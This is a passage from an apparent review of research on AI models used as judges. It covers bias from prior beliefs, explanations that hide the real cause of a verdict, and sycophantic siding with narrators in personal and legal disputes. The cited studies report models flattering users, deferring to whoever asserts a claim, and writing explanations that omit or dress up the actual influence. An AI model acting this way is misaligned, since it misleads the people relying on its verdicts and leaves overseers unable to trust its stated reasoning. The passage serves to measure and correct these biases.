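A judge may also be confident because it already has a belief about the subject, whatever the two sides argue. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. One was the bare claim "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19", which received a 1. Inserting "not" raised the score to 6 but added no evidence or argument. Human raters gave both versions a 1.

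Every model tended to score claims it agreed with higher, with an average gap of up to 3.4 points between opposite claims. Bare assertions that a model agreed with could score 6 or 7, while well-made arguments for the other side scored 1 or 2. The researchers tried four versions of the prompt, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether it agreed. None removed the bias when the claims were harmful or misinformation.

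The models may simply have been recognising the truth, so the researchers taught a model beliefs about a fictional person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. They trained OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, on 1,002 documents praising him. Its score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training another copy on critical documents had the opposite effect. These changes were much larger than the average shifts, which were only about one to two points, but they show that a belief can change the ratings when there is no truth to recognise.

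The bias also appeared when models judged debates. Seven models scored pairs of speeches with the same structure, one defending a true claim and the other a false one. On harmful claims, the true side's advantage ranged from 0.36 points for OLMo-3 7B to 2.22 for Gemma-2-9B, with GPT-4o-mini at 2.05. Asking for explicit reasoning did not reliably help, and it raised OLMo's gap from 0.36 to 2.86. In a similar test, well-written essays lost up to 3.4 points because of their conclusions. Models like these would be poor at grading debaters on skill, which human debate judges must do regardless of which side is right.

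These findings suggest that a persuasive argument may have very little effect on a judge model that firmly holds the opposite view, which contradicts the claim that eloquence decides what models believe. In many disputes, this resistance is desirable. A model judging whether bleach cures COVID-19 should use what it knows, and giving a persuasive falsehood a low rating does not lead to a wrong verdict. The experiment shows that models have trouble separating how well a case is argued from whether it is true, which matters most when someone has asked only about the quality of the argument.

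A judge may also ignore good evidence that it did not expect. Zahraei and colleagues gave models a document, presented as authoritative, that supported a claim the models believed to be false. When the claim was misinformation, Gemma-2-9B overrode the document 90% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 89% and GPT-4o-mini 39%. The models had good reason to doubt these documents, since the claims were false. But a party whose story is unusual and true would need a judge who can be persuaded by a document, and the results give no reason to think these models would treat that party differently.

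A model may have prior beliefs about landlords, but not about whether a particular carpet stain was on a particular list. Eloquence can therefore affect the verdict most in disputes about private facts, where the judge has little knowledge of its own and the evidence is balanced. It has less effect where the judge can check the answer or already has a confident belief about it. None of the 15 models dates from late 2026, so it isn't clear how far the newest judges share this bias.

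### Whether the explanations name the real cause

Judge models usually explain their verdicts, which would make bias easy to find if the explanations were accurate. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are by attaching invented labels to pairs of answers and then swapping the labels. The labels dated one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose an answer 30 percentage points more often when it carried the newer date, but none of its explanations mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing shifted by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the date either.

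Two of the six models mentioned the dates more often on the factual questions, Qwen3-235B in 57% of its explanations and Gemma-3-27B in 46%. The dates still shifted their choices by 32 and 37 points, respectively, so mentioning an influence was not enough to remove it. Every model almost never acknowledged labels about the source, such as "expert" or "human". Each test used only 100 pairs. Labels are also easier to name than a pleasant rhythm or a confident tone, so models may acknowledge the influence of wording even less in their explanations.

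In their explanations, model judges can also present a superficial feature as a merit. Tapwal and colleagues looked for judges that described padding as "detail" or an assertive tone as "precision". By an automatic measure, 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding, and 48% to 67% used language that matched the confident tone. Asking the models to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before giving a verdict made them more susceptible to such features, perhaps because each criterion gave them another way to praise the text they favoured.

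Another procedure worked better. The judge first collected quotations and notes on each criterion without giving a verdict, then scored the summaries from those notes alone. Padding and confident wording shifted at most 2% of its verdicts. This judge also correctly called most pairs of equivalent summaries a tie, while the ordinary judge almost never did. The benefit may be smaller when a judge has to name a winner. The study reports no margins of error and tested only small models.

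Sometimes a model's explanation does give the real reason for its verdict. Zahraei and colleagues examined the explanations for bare assertions that received high scores. In 88% of them, the model wrote that the argument lacked evidence but still rated it highly, often because it was "generally accepted truth". In another 11%, it cited an unspecified scientific consensus, and in 1% it cited particular studies or institutions that the argument never mentioned. Prior belief is therefore easier to detect in an explanation than the influence of a label, probably because a model treats the truth of a claim as an acceptable reason to give.

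Asking a model to check its own verdict for bias corrects only some of its errors. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its decisions in Yin and colleagues' citation test, it corrected 28 of its 106 errors, while a warning before the verdict corrected 62. In a typical failure, the model identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

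Newer models can describe and reject an irrelevant influence. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 replied that "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy" before choosing the better one. Across the test, such claims still changed about 6 in 100 of the model's verdicts beyond the noise floor.

An inaccurate explanation can also mislead the person it is meant to help. In the hiring experiment, the models' explanations criticized missing detail in 60 of 66 interviews with hedged answers and in 53 of 66 with confident ones, although the content was the same. A rejected candidate who believed the explanation would add detail, even though deleting "I think" would have raised the score.

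## How models judge conflicts between people

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel usually tells the story alone, so the model has no reply from the other person and no documents to check. It can still judge whether the teller behaved badly if events happened as described, because people often admit things that count against them. But it can't tell whether the account is accurate or what the other person would add.

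Readers of the forum r/AmITheAsshole also hear only one side of a dispute, and they regularly blame the writer. Researchers have therefore used the forum to compare models with people who had the same evidence.

### How often models side with the teller

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,000 posts whose writers the forum's users had blamed (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases.

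That figure shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but not that they favour whoever tells the story. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models could only answer that the writer was or was not "the asshole", so random guessing would have cleared about half of the writers. A test for favouritism would also need posts whose writers the forum had cleared. The article gives a human figure of 0% for comparison, but this is because the test used only posts whose writers the forum had blamed.

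The article's other tests let models reply freely. On 3,027 requests for general advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, including forging a former supervisor's signature. These rates exclude replies that took no explicit stance, which left only 885 of the 3,027 advice replies for a typical model. The headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, appears to be the average of the gaps in the three tests.

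A better check for favouritism is the test for moral sycophancy, in which the model is given each side's version of a quarrel separately. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a later version of the *Social Sycophancy* paper, includes such a test, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that its models affirmed both sides in nearly half of cases. Deciding each verdict by coin flip would clear both sides only a quarter of the time. But a model that is lenient with everyone would also clear both sides, whoever was telling the story. Only an account with no narrator, such as a transcript, could separate leniency from favouritism.

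A model's judgment of a conflict can affect how willing people are to make amends. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the approving model rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to make amends than those who talked to the critical one. In a related experiment, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from the forum, and whether the model's tone was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to these ratings. None of the experiments included a neutral model, so some of the difference between the approving and critical models may come from the criticism.

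### Telling the same quarrel another way

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked how much a verdict depends on how one person tells the story. They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each in 11 ways. Four other models then either blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or asked for more information.

The rewrites fell into three groups. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view changes retold the post in the first or third person, without the forum's slang. Persuasion cues added one sentence, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" or "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The table shows how often each kind of rewrite changed the verdict.

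| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| **All four** | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits had no effect beyond noise, but their noise floor is probably too high for that comparison. They set it at the share of posts on which three runs of the original text did not all agree. Each rewritten post, however, got a single verdict, which they compared with the majority of those three runs. If a model departs from its usual verdict with a small probability *e*, three runs fail to agree with a probability of about 3*e*, but one new run differs from the majority with a probability of only about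 *e*. If the model is evenly split between two verdicts, these probabilities are 75% and 50%. A comparable floor would therefore be between a third and two thirds of the one in the table, or roughly 3% to 6% on average. Measured against that, surface edits may have changed a few verdicts and persuasion cues changed more, but both had much less effect than point of view.

Most of the large effect attributed to point of view appeared without any change of narrator. Rewrites that kept "I" as the narrator changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for rewrites in the third person.

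The models also received different instructions for the original and rewritten posts. They had to decide whether the poster of an original post was "the asshole" and answer with the forum's abbreviations, while for the rewritten posts they chose from plainer labels such as "at fault". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested changes to the instructions alone on 100 unaltered posts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, changed 22.5%.

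These figures are not directly comparable with the 24.3%, because the 100 posts were split equally among four kinds of verdict. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were much less stable than verdicts against the other party, and were rarer in the full set. But the changed instructions could plausibly explain much of the apparent effect of point of view. To measure the effect of point of view alone, an experimenter would have to give the models the same instructions for both kinds of narration.

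The persuasion cues are closer to what people mean by making a good case for oneself, but one of them, an added sentence of self-justification, raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious, and ended by asking whether he was wrong. When this question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

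This is evidence against the simplest account of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with whatever the user seems to believe. It is weaker evidence about eloquence, because some edits changed the evidence as well as the wording. The rewriting model could delete sentences that contradicted the new one, and in one published example it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up", a sign of remorse that many people would count in the narrator's favour. Other cues added evidence that a judge may reasonably consider, such as the narrator admitting to having reacted this way before or saying that most friends disapprove. The friends' disapproval shifted verdicts most, raising the share against the narrator by 4.3 points.

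The researchers also gave the models some posts with no instructions, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the replies gave no verdict. Another model sorted these replies into categories. It agreed with human readers only moderately well on the exact category, but much better on whether the narrator was to blame. Sorting errors can't easily explain such a large drop. The models seem reluctant to blame a narrator unless someone asks for a verdict, so the 51% in Cheng and colleagues' forced-choice test may understate how often a chatbot sides with its user in ordinary conversation.

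Reasoning at length before answering barely made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts more consistent. The model gave the same verdict under three sets of instructions 67.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it.

### Changing one name to "Me"

Rewriting a story changes it in many small ways. Farzi, Dietz and Carton (2026), in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, avoided this by changing only one speaker's name in a transcript. They used arguments between Wikipedia editors, with no added narration. Each argument ended in a personal attack that human annotators had identified. The model read the transcript and had to say whose behaviour was more problematic. In some versions, the label "Me" replaced one editor's username.

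When the transcript identified everyone by username, the models blamed the attacker 66.7% of the time. That fell to 58.5% when the attacker was labeled "Me" and rose to 70.5% when another participant was, a range of 12 points. With the attack removed from the transcript, the range grew to 16.5 points. The label therefore mattered more when the models had less evidence, just as presentation mattered more when the choice between answers was close.

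When asked whether the conversation ended in an attack, the models answered yes about equally often under every labelling, so the bias did not come from failing to notice the attack. Even when a model correctly detected the attack, it blamed the attacker 10 percentage points less often if the attacker was labelled "Me".

Labelling someone other than the attacker "Me" can raise a model's accuracy without improving its understanding of the quarrel. When two people are arguing, a model that avoids choosing "Me" can only choose the attacker. The researchers checked this with a related question, which asked who had made the attack. Labelling the innocent person "Me" raised accuracy by 13.1 points in conversations between two people. With six people, avoiding "Me" still left five candidates, and the gain disappeared (−0.7 points). The fall in blame when the attacker is "Me" is therefore more informative.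 It was 8.2 points with the attack visible and 9.9 without it.

Even those averages describe no model well. The table shows how often each model blamed the attacker when it could see the whole conversation.

| Model | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Someone else is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 62% | 43% | 73% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 63% | 45% | 74% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 60% | 57% | 62% |
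| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 78% | 76% | 77% |

Two of the four models account for nearly all the effect. The three open models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The label hardly affected GPT-4.1 mini, the best judge of the four. Farzi and colleagues describe the bias as a general property of current models, but their results fit at least as well with a weakness of some small models.

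The label "Me" is also ambiguous, because a model that gives it as the answer to who behaved worse may in effect be naming itself. If models avoid that answer for this reason, the result would look the same as loyalty to the user. Labelling the speaker "the person asking" would separate the two explanations.

### Judging a speaker instead of a claim

A model that mediates a dispute may be judging between people who are not its users. In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) tested a simple version of this with 790 factual questions. In one condition, the model read a statement that the correct answer to a question was X, and had to say whether the statement was correct. In the other, it read an exchange in which one speaker asked the question and a second gave the same answer, and had to say whether the second speaker was correct.

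GPT-4o mini accepted more answers, both true and false, when they were attributed to a speaker than when they were presented as statements. It accepted 75.1% of true answers from a speaker, up from 60.2% as statements, but rejected only 67.3% of false ones, down from 80.3%. Its average accuracy therefore barely changed, from 70.2% to 71.2%. Llama 3.1 8B shifted slightly the other way, rejecting more answers when they were attributed to a speaker.

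*DialDefer*, the 2026 follow-up by Rabbani and colleagues, turns this pattern into a score. Let *A* be accuracy in each condition:

score = (*A*\[correct speaker\] − *A*\[true statement\]) − (*A*\[incorrect speaker\] − *A*\[false statement\]).

For GPT-4o mini, the figures above give 14.9 − (−13.0) = 27.9. A positive score means the model agrees more with speakers than with statements. The score adds two shifts towards "yes", so 27.9 means the model said yes about 14 points more often on average.

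In the version published at a conference in July 2026, Rabbani and colleagues tested five models. The average absolute score was 15.9, while accuracy changed by less than two points. The sign of the score depended on the subject. In the preprint, GPT-4o scored −53 on graduate-level science questions and +58 on quarrels from another Reddit forum, r/AmIOverreacting.

The researchers took 280 real quarrels and replaced "I" and "me" with neutral speaker labels. Each model then judged a claim that one party was, or was not, overreacting, presented either as a bare statement or as the other party's opinion. All four models in the preprint had their highest scores on these conversations. Gemma-3-12B reached +86, which means it answered yes about 43 percentage points more often when the claim came from a party to the quarrel.

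The correct answers for these quarrels are doubtful, because the researchers assumed that if one party was not overreacting, the other was. But the score doesn't depend on which answers are correct. It adds the shift towards "yes" for a claim to the shift for the opposite claim, so swapping the right and wrong answers doesn't change it. Whatever the right answers were, the models became more willing to agree that a person was overreacting, or that the same person was not, depending on what the other party asserted.

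Part of the effect on the factual questions may come from the wording. "The correct answer is X" is a stricter claim than "X", since an incomplete answer can be true without being the correct one. GPT-4o mini rejected "digging" as the correct answer to what archaeologists spend most of their time doing, calling it "overly simplistic", but accepted it when a speaker said it. This difference in strictness can't explain why GPT-4o mini's score fell by 16.2 points when the researchers relabelled the speaker as a language model. Labelling the speaker "User" left the score almost unchanged, and names suggesting a different sex or ethnicity also made little difference.

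Attempts to fix the problem tended to overcorrect. Rabbani and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen-2.5-7B, which started with a score of +33.8 on nine sets of questions. Telling it to be honest lowered the score to +10.4 without improving accuracy, and made it too sceptical of speakers on three of the nine sets. Further training on examples of consistent judgment lowered the score to +9.7 and raised accuracy by 22 points, but also made the model too sceptical on three sets. On the Reddit quarrels, which the training had not covered, the retrained model agreed with everything. A model can therefore have a low average score because it trusts speakers too much in some disputes and too little in others.

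### Three causes that look alike

If a model sides with a tenant after reading only the tenant's polished letter, there are at least three possible reasons. The model may favour the tenant because the tenant is its user, it may be relying on the letter as its only evidence, or it may be responding to how well the letter tells the story. Only the third is a response to eloquence. Hiding who the user is would help with favouritism, and hearing from the landlord would help with one-sided evidence, but neither would stop a model from preferring the better writer.

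The "Me" experiment comes closest to isolating favouritism, because it changed neither the evidence nor how the story was told. The effect was large in two small models and almost absent in GPT-4.1 mini. Part of this effect may come from training data rather than flattery. Farzi and colleagues point out that in collections of personal conflicts, narrators are less often at fault than the people they describe. A model may have learned this pattern and applied it to anyone called "Me".

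*DialDefer* removes the user and still finds that models give weight to a claim because somebody asserts it. This is close to treating narration as evidence, but a bare opinion that someone is overreacting contains less information than an account of what that person did.

Believing a narrator is often reasonable, too. A model that hears only that the landlord kept $900 for a stain recorded on the signed list has some reason to think the landlord was wrong. But it would be a mistake to give a firm verdict when the landlord might have a good answer. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) gave GPT, Claude and Gemini models descriptions of ambiguous social situations and found that only 9 of 72 replies left the ambiguity open. The paper argues that this habit of settling on one interpretation is broader than sycophancy, since a model can do it without agreeing with the user. A model with this habit would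 be especially vulnerable to a one-sided story, because the story already supplies an interpretation.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of eloquence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits did not make posts better written, and several of their persuasion cues added evidence. An experiment that isolated it would resemble the one designed for the deposit dispute, with the same facts told plainly or eloquently and neither party as the user. Without such an experiment, the common observation that chatbots side with whoever tells them the story is not evidence that eloquence sways them.

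### Restating both accounts before the verdict

One possible remedy is to have someone else restate both accounts in plain, neutral language before the model judges them. This would remove differences in polish and hide which party is the user. A model could restate the accounts cheaply, as long as a different model gave the verdict. None of the studies above tested the whole procedure, but they suggest several ways that restating the accounts could itself change the verdict.

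Restating a claim in the third person can make it sound like a fact. If a tenant writes "he refused to talk to me", a neutral version might read "the landlord refused to discuss the matter", which sounds more objective but rests on the same evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' explanations were slightly more confident when the story was in the third person, as one would expect if the models had taken the account as established. A neutral retelling could therefore make one party's account more persuasive when the other party hasn't spoken.

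The restater could write "the tenant says that the landlord refused" instead. But *DialDefer* found that attributing a claim to a person can make a model more likely to accept it. Attributing claims is safer when the restater does it the same way for both parties, since any extra trust would then go to both. The restatement should also mark which points the parties agree on and which they dispute, so that the judge doesn't mistake an unanswered allegation for an admitted one.

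A retelling can also lose details that matter. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's published examples, the narrator had received a gaming chair from "my ex". In the rewrite, the narrator became "the main person" and the ex became "their partner". Someone judging whether the narrator may keep the chair might care whether the couple had separated. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all preserved the core conflict, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva caution that a change of viewpoint can subtly alter how responsible someone seems for their actions or how deliberate those actions seem.

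Neutral wording may also add an interpretation. Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, compared how models explained 32 pairs of social situations, first with named groups and then with descriptions of the groups' roles. A Black employee whom colleagues repeatedly interrupted became someone in a role with "weaker default authority". This description gives the model a reason for the interruptions, which may be the point in dispute. For 12 of the 32 pairs with GPT-5.1 and 11 with GPT-5 mini, a difference in how the model treated the two groups became less stable when Han considered the role-based versions together with versions that supplied explicit evidence. Some of these changes may be improvements, but they show that removing labels is not neutral.

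Asking a model to take an outsider's view can also shift its answers. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' own responses to persuasive arguments with their predictions of how a third party would respond. When predicting a third party's response, all the models leaned towards saying the argument would fail. Predicting someone else's reaction differs from judging a quarrel, but the result is a reason to keep the judge's role fixed when testing the effect of a restatement.

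To test the remedy, two different models could each restate both accounts of the same quarrels, and a third could judge the original letters and all the restatements under identical instructions. If the verdict changed between two faithful restatements about as often as between the original letters and a restatement, the procedure would mostly be replacing the influence of the parties' wording with the influence of the restater's wording. The experimenter should also check that a decisive fact still changes the verdict, since a restatement bland enough to hide that fact would make the judge look impartial when it lacked the information to weigh the merits.

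## How models decide legal cases argued by stronger and weaker advocates

A court hears both sides of a dispute, while a chatbot is usually told only one. But in court, one side often has the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis measured how much a better advocate influences a judge model's decisions, using appeals on which real judges had disagreed.

### Fifteen appeals and four advocates

The experiment used 15 split decisions, five each from the US federal Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Supreme Court of Ireland. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument, one for each side. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then served as advocates. For each side of each case, every advocate wrote five arguments of up to 300 words from the facts alone, and five more after reading the real parties'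 arguments.

In each trial, a different advocate argued for each party. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so neither should have had better cases overall. Suttle and Lillis gave the same 1,200 trials to 20 judge set-ups, for 24,000 trials in all. The judge models ranged from GPT-5.1 to the small Qwen3-8B, and each had one version that reasoned more and one that reasoned less.

### A score for persuadability

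These are hard cases, so the score depends on which advocate wins and not on whether the verdict is right. Suppose that two advocates meet in *n* trials and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them. The judge's pairwise persuadability is

*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

The score measures how far the stronger advocate's win rate is from 50%, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Suttle and Lillis also average each judge's scores across all six pairs of advocates.

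A judge that ignored the arguments would still score above zero on average. Each advocate would win whenever chance gave it the side that the judge preferred, and 100 such draws rarely split exactly 50–50. Because the formula takes an absolute value, 54–46 and 46–54 both score 0.04 instead of cancelling out. The expected score for such a judge is about 1/√(2π*n*), or 0.04 for 100 trials. The experiment had about 100 trials per pair for each judge and each kind of argument, so the baseline is 0.04 for the averages and about 0.08 for the highest of a judge's six pairs.

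The distortion shrinks as the real difference grows. If the stronger advocate's true win rate is 60%, for example, the expected score is 0.101 instead of 0.100. All 20 judges scored above the baselines. Their averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, and the lowest score for any judge's most lopsided pair was 0.13.

The judges' scores are not independent, however, because all the judges read the same prompts. If GPT-5.1 was assigned the easier side more often by chance, every judge that recognised the easier side would have looked persuadable. Such luck could add a few hundredths to many scores at once, but it could not produce the highest ones.

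### How often the stronger advocate won

An average score of 0.08 to 0.20 means the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of cases. In the most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won from 63% to over 90% of cases, depending on the judge. The rate was highest with DeepSeek's chat model as judge. The large closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ruled for the stronger advocate in 66% to 79% of these cases.

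The judges also responded to the cases themselves. Depending on the judge and the kind of argument, they significantly favoured one party in 6 to 14 of the 15 cases, whoever was arguing. The better advocate still shifted the odds, often by a lot.

Two follow-up experiments looked for the causes of a low score. In one, Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. In the other, the judge decided a case without arguments, then read a single argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. The judge read this argument either in a fresh prompt or in a conversation that included its earlier answer. The table shows seven of the 20 judges. The win rates come from trials in which the advocates had seen only the facts.

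| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Verdict changed when order reversed | Gave way to one argument, fresh prompt | Gave way to one argument, earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 61% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 61% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 60% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| **DeepSeek chat** | 69% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 70% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
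| **Magistral Small** | 61% | 38% | 86% | 92% |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 59% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

For Gemini, the last three columns describe version 3.1, because Google had withdrawn the earlier one. The table shows the minimal-reasoning version of GPT-5 nano and, for the other models with two versions, the one that reasoned more.

Magistral Small and Gemini have similarly low scores in the first column, but Magistral Small yielded to a single opposing argument 86% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini. Suttle and Lillis suggest that weak judges such as Magistral Small pick almost at random between two arguments, which keeps their scores low, but agree when there is only one. The large closed models yielded much less often in a fresh prompt, so their low scores more plausibly reflect their own judgments.

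Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way to a new argument five times as often when the conversation included its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, because the new argument then seems to be a user's objection. The problem should largely disappear in court, where a model receives two opposing submissions and has no single user to agree with.

### Reversing the order

Across the 20 judges, reversing the order changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts. Eight judges had a consistent position bias, three towards the first party and five towards the second. Suttle and Lillis argue that order still mattered for the other 12, because the judges were much more consistent when they decided the cases without arguments, giving their most common answer to a case 71% to 97% of the time.

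These numbers must be converted before they can show how many verdicts would change by chance. If a judge gives its usual answer with probability *c*, two runs disagree with probability 2*c*(1 − *c*), which can be nearly twice the share of unusual answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs should disagree on at most 6% of cases. Reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts, which points to a real effect of order. The version of Gemini that reasoned less gave its usual answer 89% of the time, so chance alone could change between 11% and 20% of its verdicts, depending on how the unusual answers were spread over the cases. Reversing the order changed 11%, so there is no sign of an order effect in that judge.

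GPT-5 nano's 58% is close to the 50% expected from a coin toss, and with 116 pairs of trials the difference could easily be due to chance. Repeating the same prompts with the arguments included would better measure how much verdicts vary by chance, since two opposing arguments might make a judge less certain than the facts alone would.

### Better points or better prose?

GPT-5.1 may have beaten GPT-4o by finding better legal points, which ought to sway a judge. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had models argue against copies of themselves. One copy had read the real parties' arguments, while the other had read only the facts. Reading the arguments should give a model good points without making it a better writer.

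Suttle and Lillis ran eight of these match-ups, with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as advocates before four judges, and the informed copy won more often in all eight. Its win rate was 56% to 68% for GPT-4o and 51% to 59% for GPT-5.1. Only the 68% result, with DeepSeek's chat model as judge, was statistically significant on its own. They treat the eight wins as eight coin tosses all landing heads, which has a probability of 1 in 256.

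That overstates the evidence, because the match-ups share cases and advocates, and the judges may favor the same arguments. If the four judges always agreed, there would be only two independent results, and both would come out this way by chance a quarter of the time. The strength of the evidence is somewhere between these extremes. Content probably helped, and it seems to have helped the weaker advocate more.

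Content may not explain most of GPT-5.1's advantage. Even when both advocates had read the real arguments, the stronger one won 66% to over 90% of cases in the most lopsided pairings. This could be due to style or to the choice of points, since the 300-word limit forces advocates to leave out material that the judge then never sees.

GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 chose different kinds of argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the main argument in each submission. GPT-4o relied mainly on the law's purpose in 66% of cases and on its wording in 14%, compared with 36% and 35% for GPT-5.1. Submissions that relied mainly on the wording won more often. Suttle and Lillis point out that advocates may fall back on the law's purpose when the wording is against them. But these two models argued both sides of the same cases, so the difference between them must come partly from choice. The labels are rough, since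 Claude's label for the main argument matched the human one only half the time in a sample of 50.

The number of arguments also affected some models' decisions. All four Qwen set-ups favoured the side that made more arguments, while both versions of Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. An extra argument may be a new reason or just padding, and the people who checked the counts seldom agreed on what counted as a separate argument.

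Suttle and Lillis also compared the three jurisdictions. Models probably know American law better than Irish law, so if they respond to legal content, they should recognise strong arguments better in the American cases. Persuadability was lower for Ireland than for the United States in 34 of 40 comparisons. But each jurisdiction had only five cases, which may have differed in other ways. Splitting the trials by jurisdiction also left about 32 for each pair of advocates, which raises the expected score of a judge unaffected by the advocates from 0.04 to 0.07. Many of the Irish scores were between 0.06 and 0.11, so some judges may not have responded to the advocates at all in the Irish cases.

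### Two law graduates disagree

If judge models reward good legal argument, lawyers should rank the advocates in roughly the same order. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and choose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the judge models did. But the judge models consistently ranked GPT-4o last, while one graduate put Gemini 3 Pro last and the other Claude Sonnet 4.5.

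This is weak evidence that the models were responding to a polish that lawyers don't value, because the graduates barely agreed with each other. They agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, where guessing would produce about 90. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.116. Each advocate appeared in 90 of the comparisons, so its win rate is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points. GPT-4o won 44% of its comparisons with one graduate and 49% with the other, and its true rank could well be last.

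The tasks also differed, since the graduates compared two arguments for the same party while the judge models decided between opposing parties. Even a clear disagreement between the graduates and the models would be ambiguous, because the models might be noticing legal weaknesses that recent graduates miss. A comparison with senior judges would be better, and Suttle and Lillis recommend one.

A more direct test would have GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 rewrite each other's submissions without adding or dropping any points. This would show whether the win rate depends on the points or the prose.

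### Sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants

Advocates also try to make their clients likeable, and this can sway human judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent favoured the defendant, and whether the defendant had sympathetic but legally irrelevant traits. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the defendant's traits changed the rate at which judges upheld the conviction by 45 percentage points. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges discussed the precedent in their written reasons but never mentioned the defendant's character.

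In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the defendant's character did not. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn had found the same pattern in 91 students at elite American law schools.

In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy, but these instructions made no difference. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

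Whether this makes GPT-4o a better judge is debatable. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote Posner and Saran's view that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when it would produce a bad outcome. Posner and Saran also reason that GPT-4o is a worse judge than professionals because it decided like the students, who are worse judges than professionals. But students could be worse judges overall and still be right to ignore a defendant's character.

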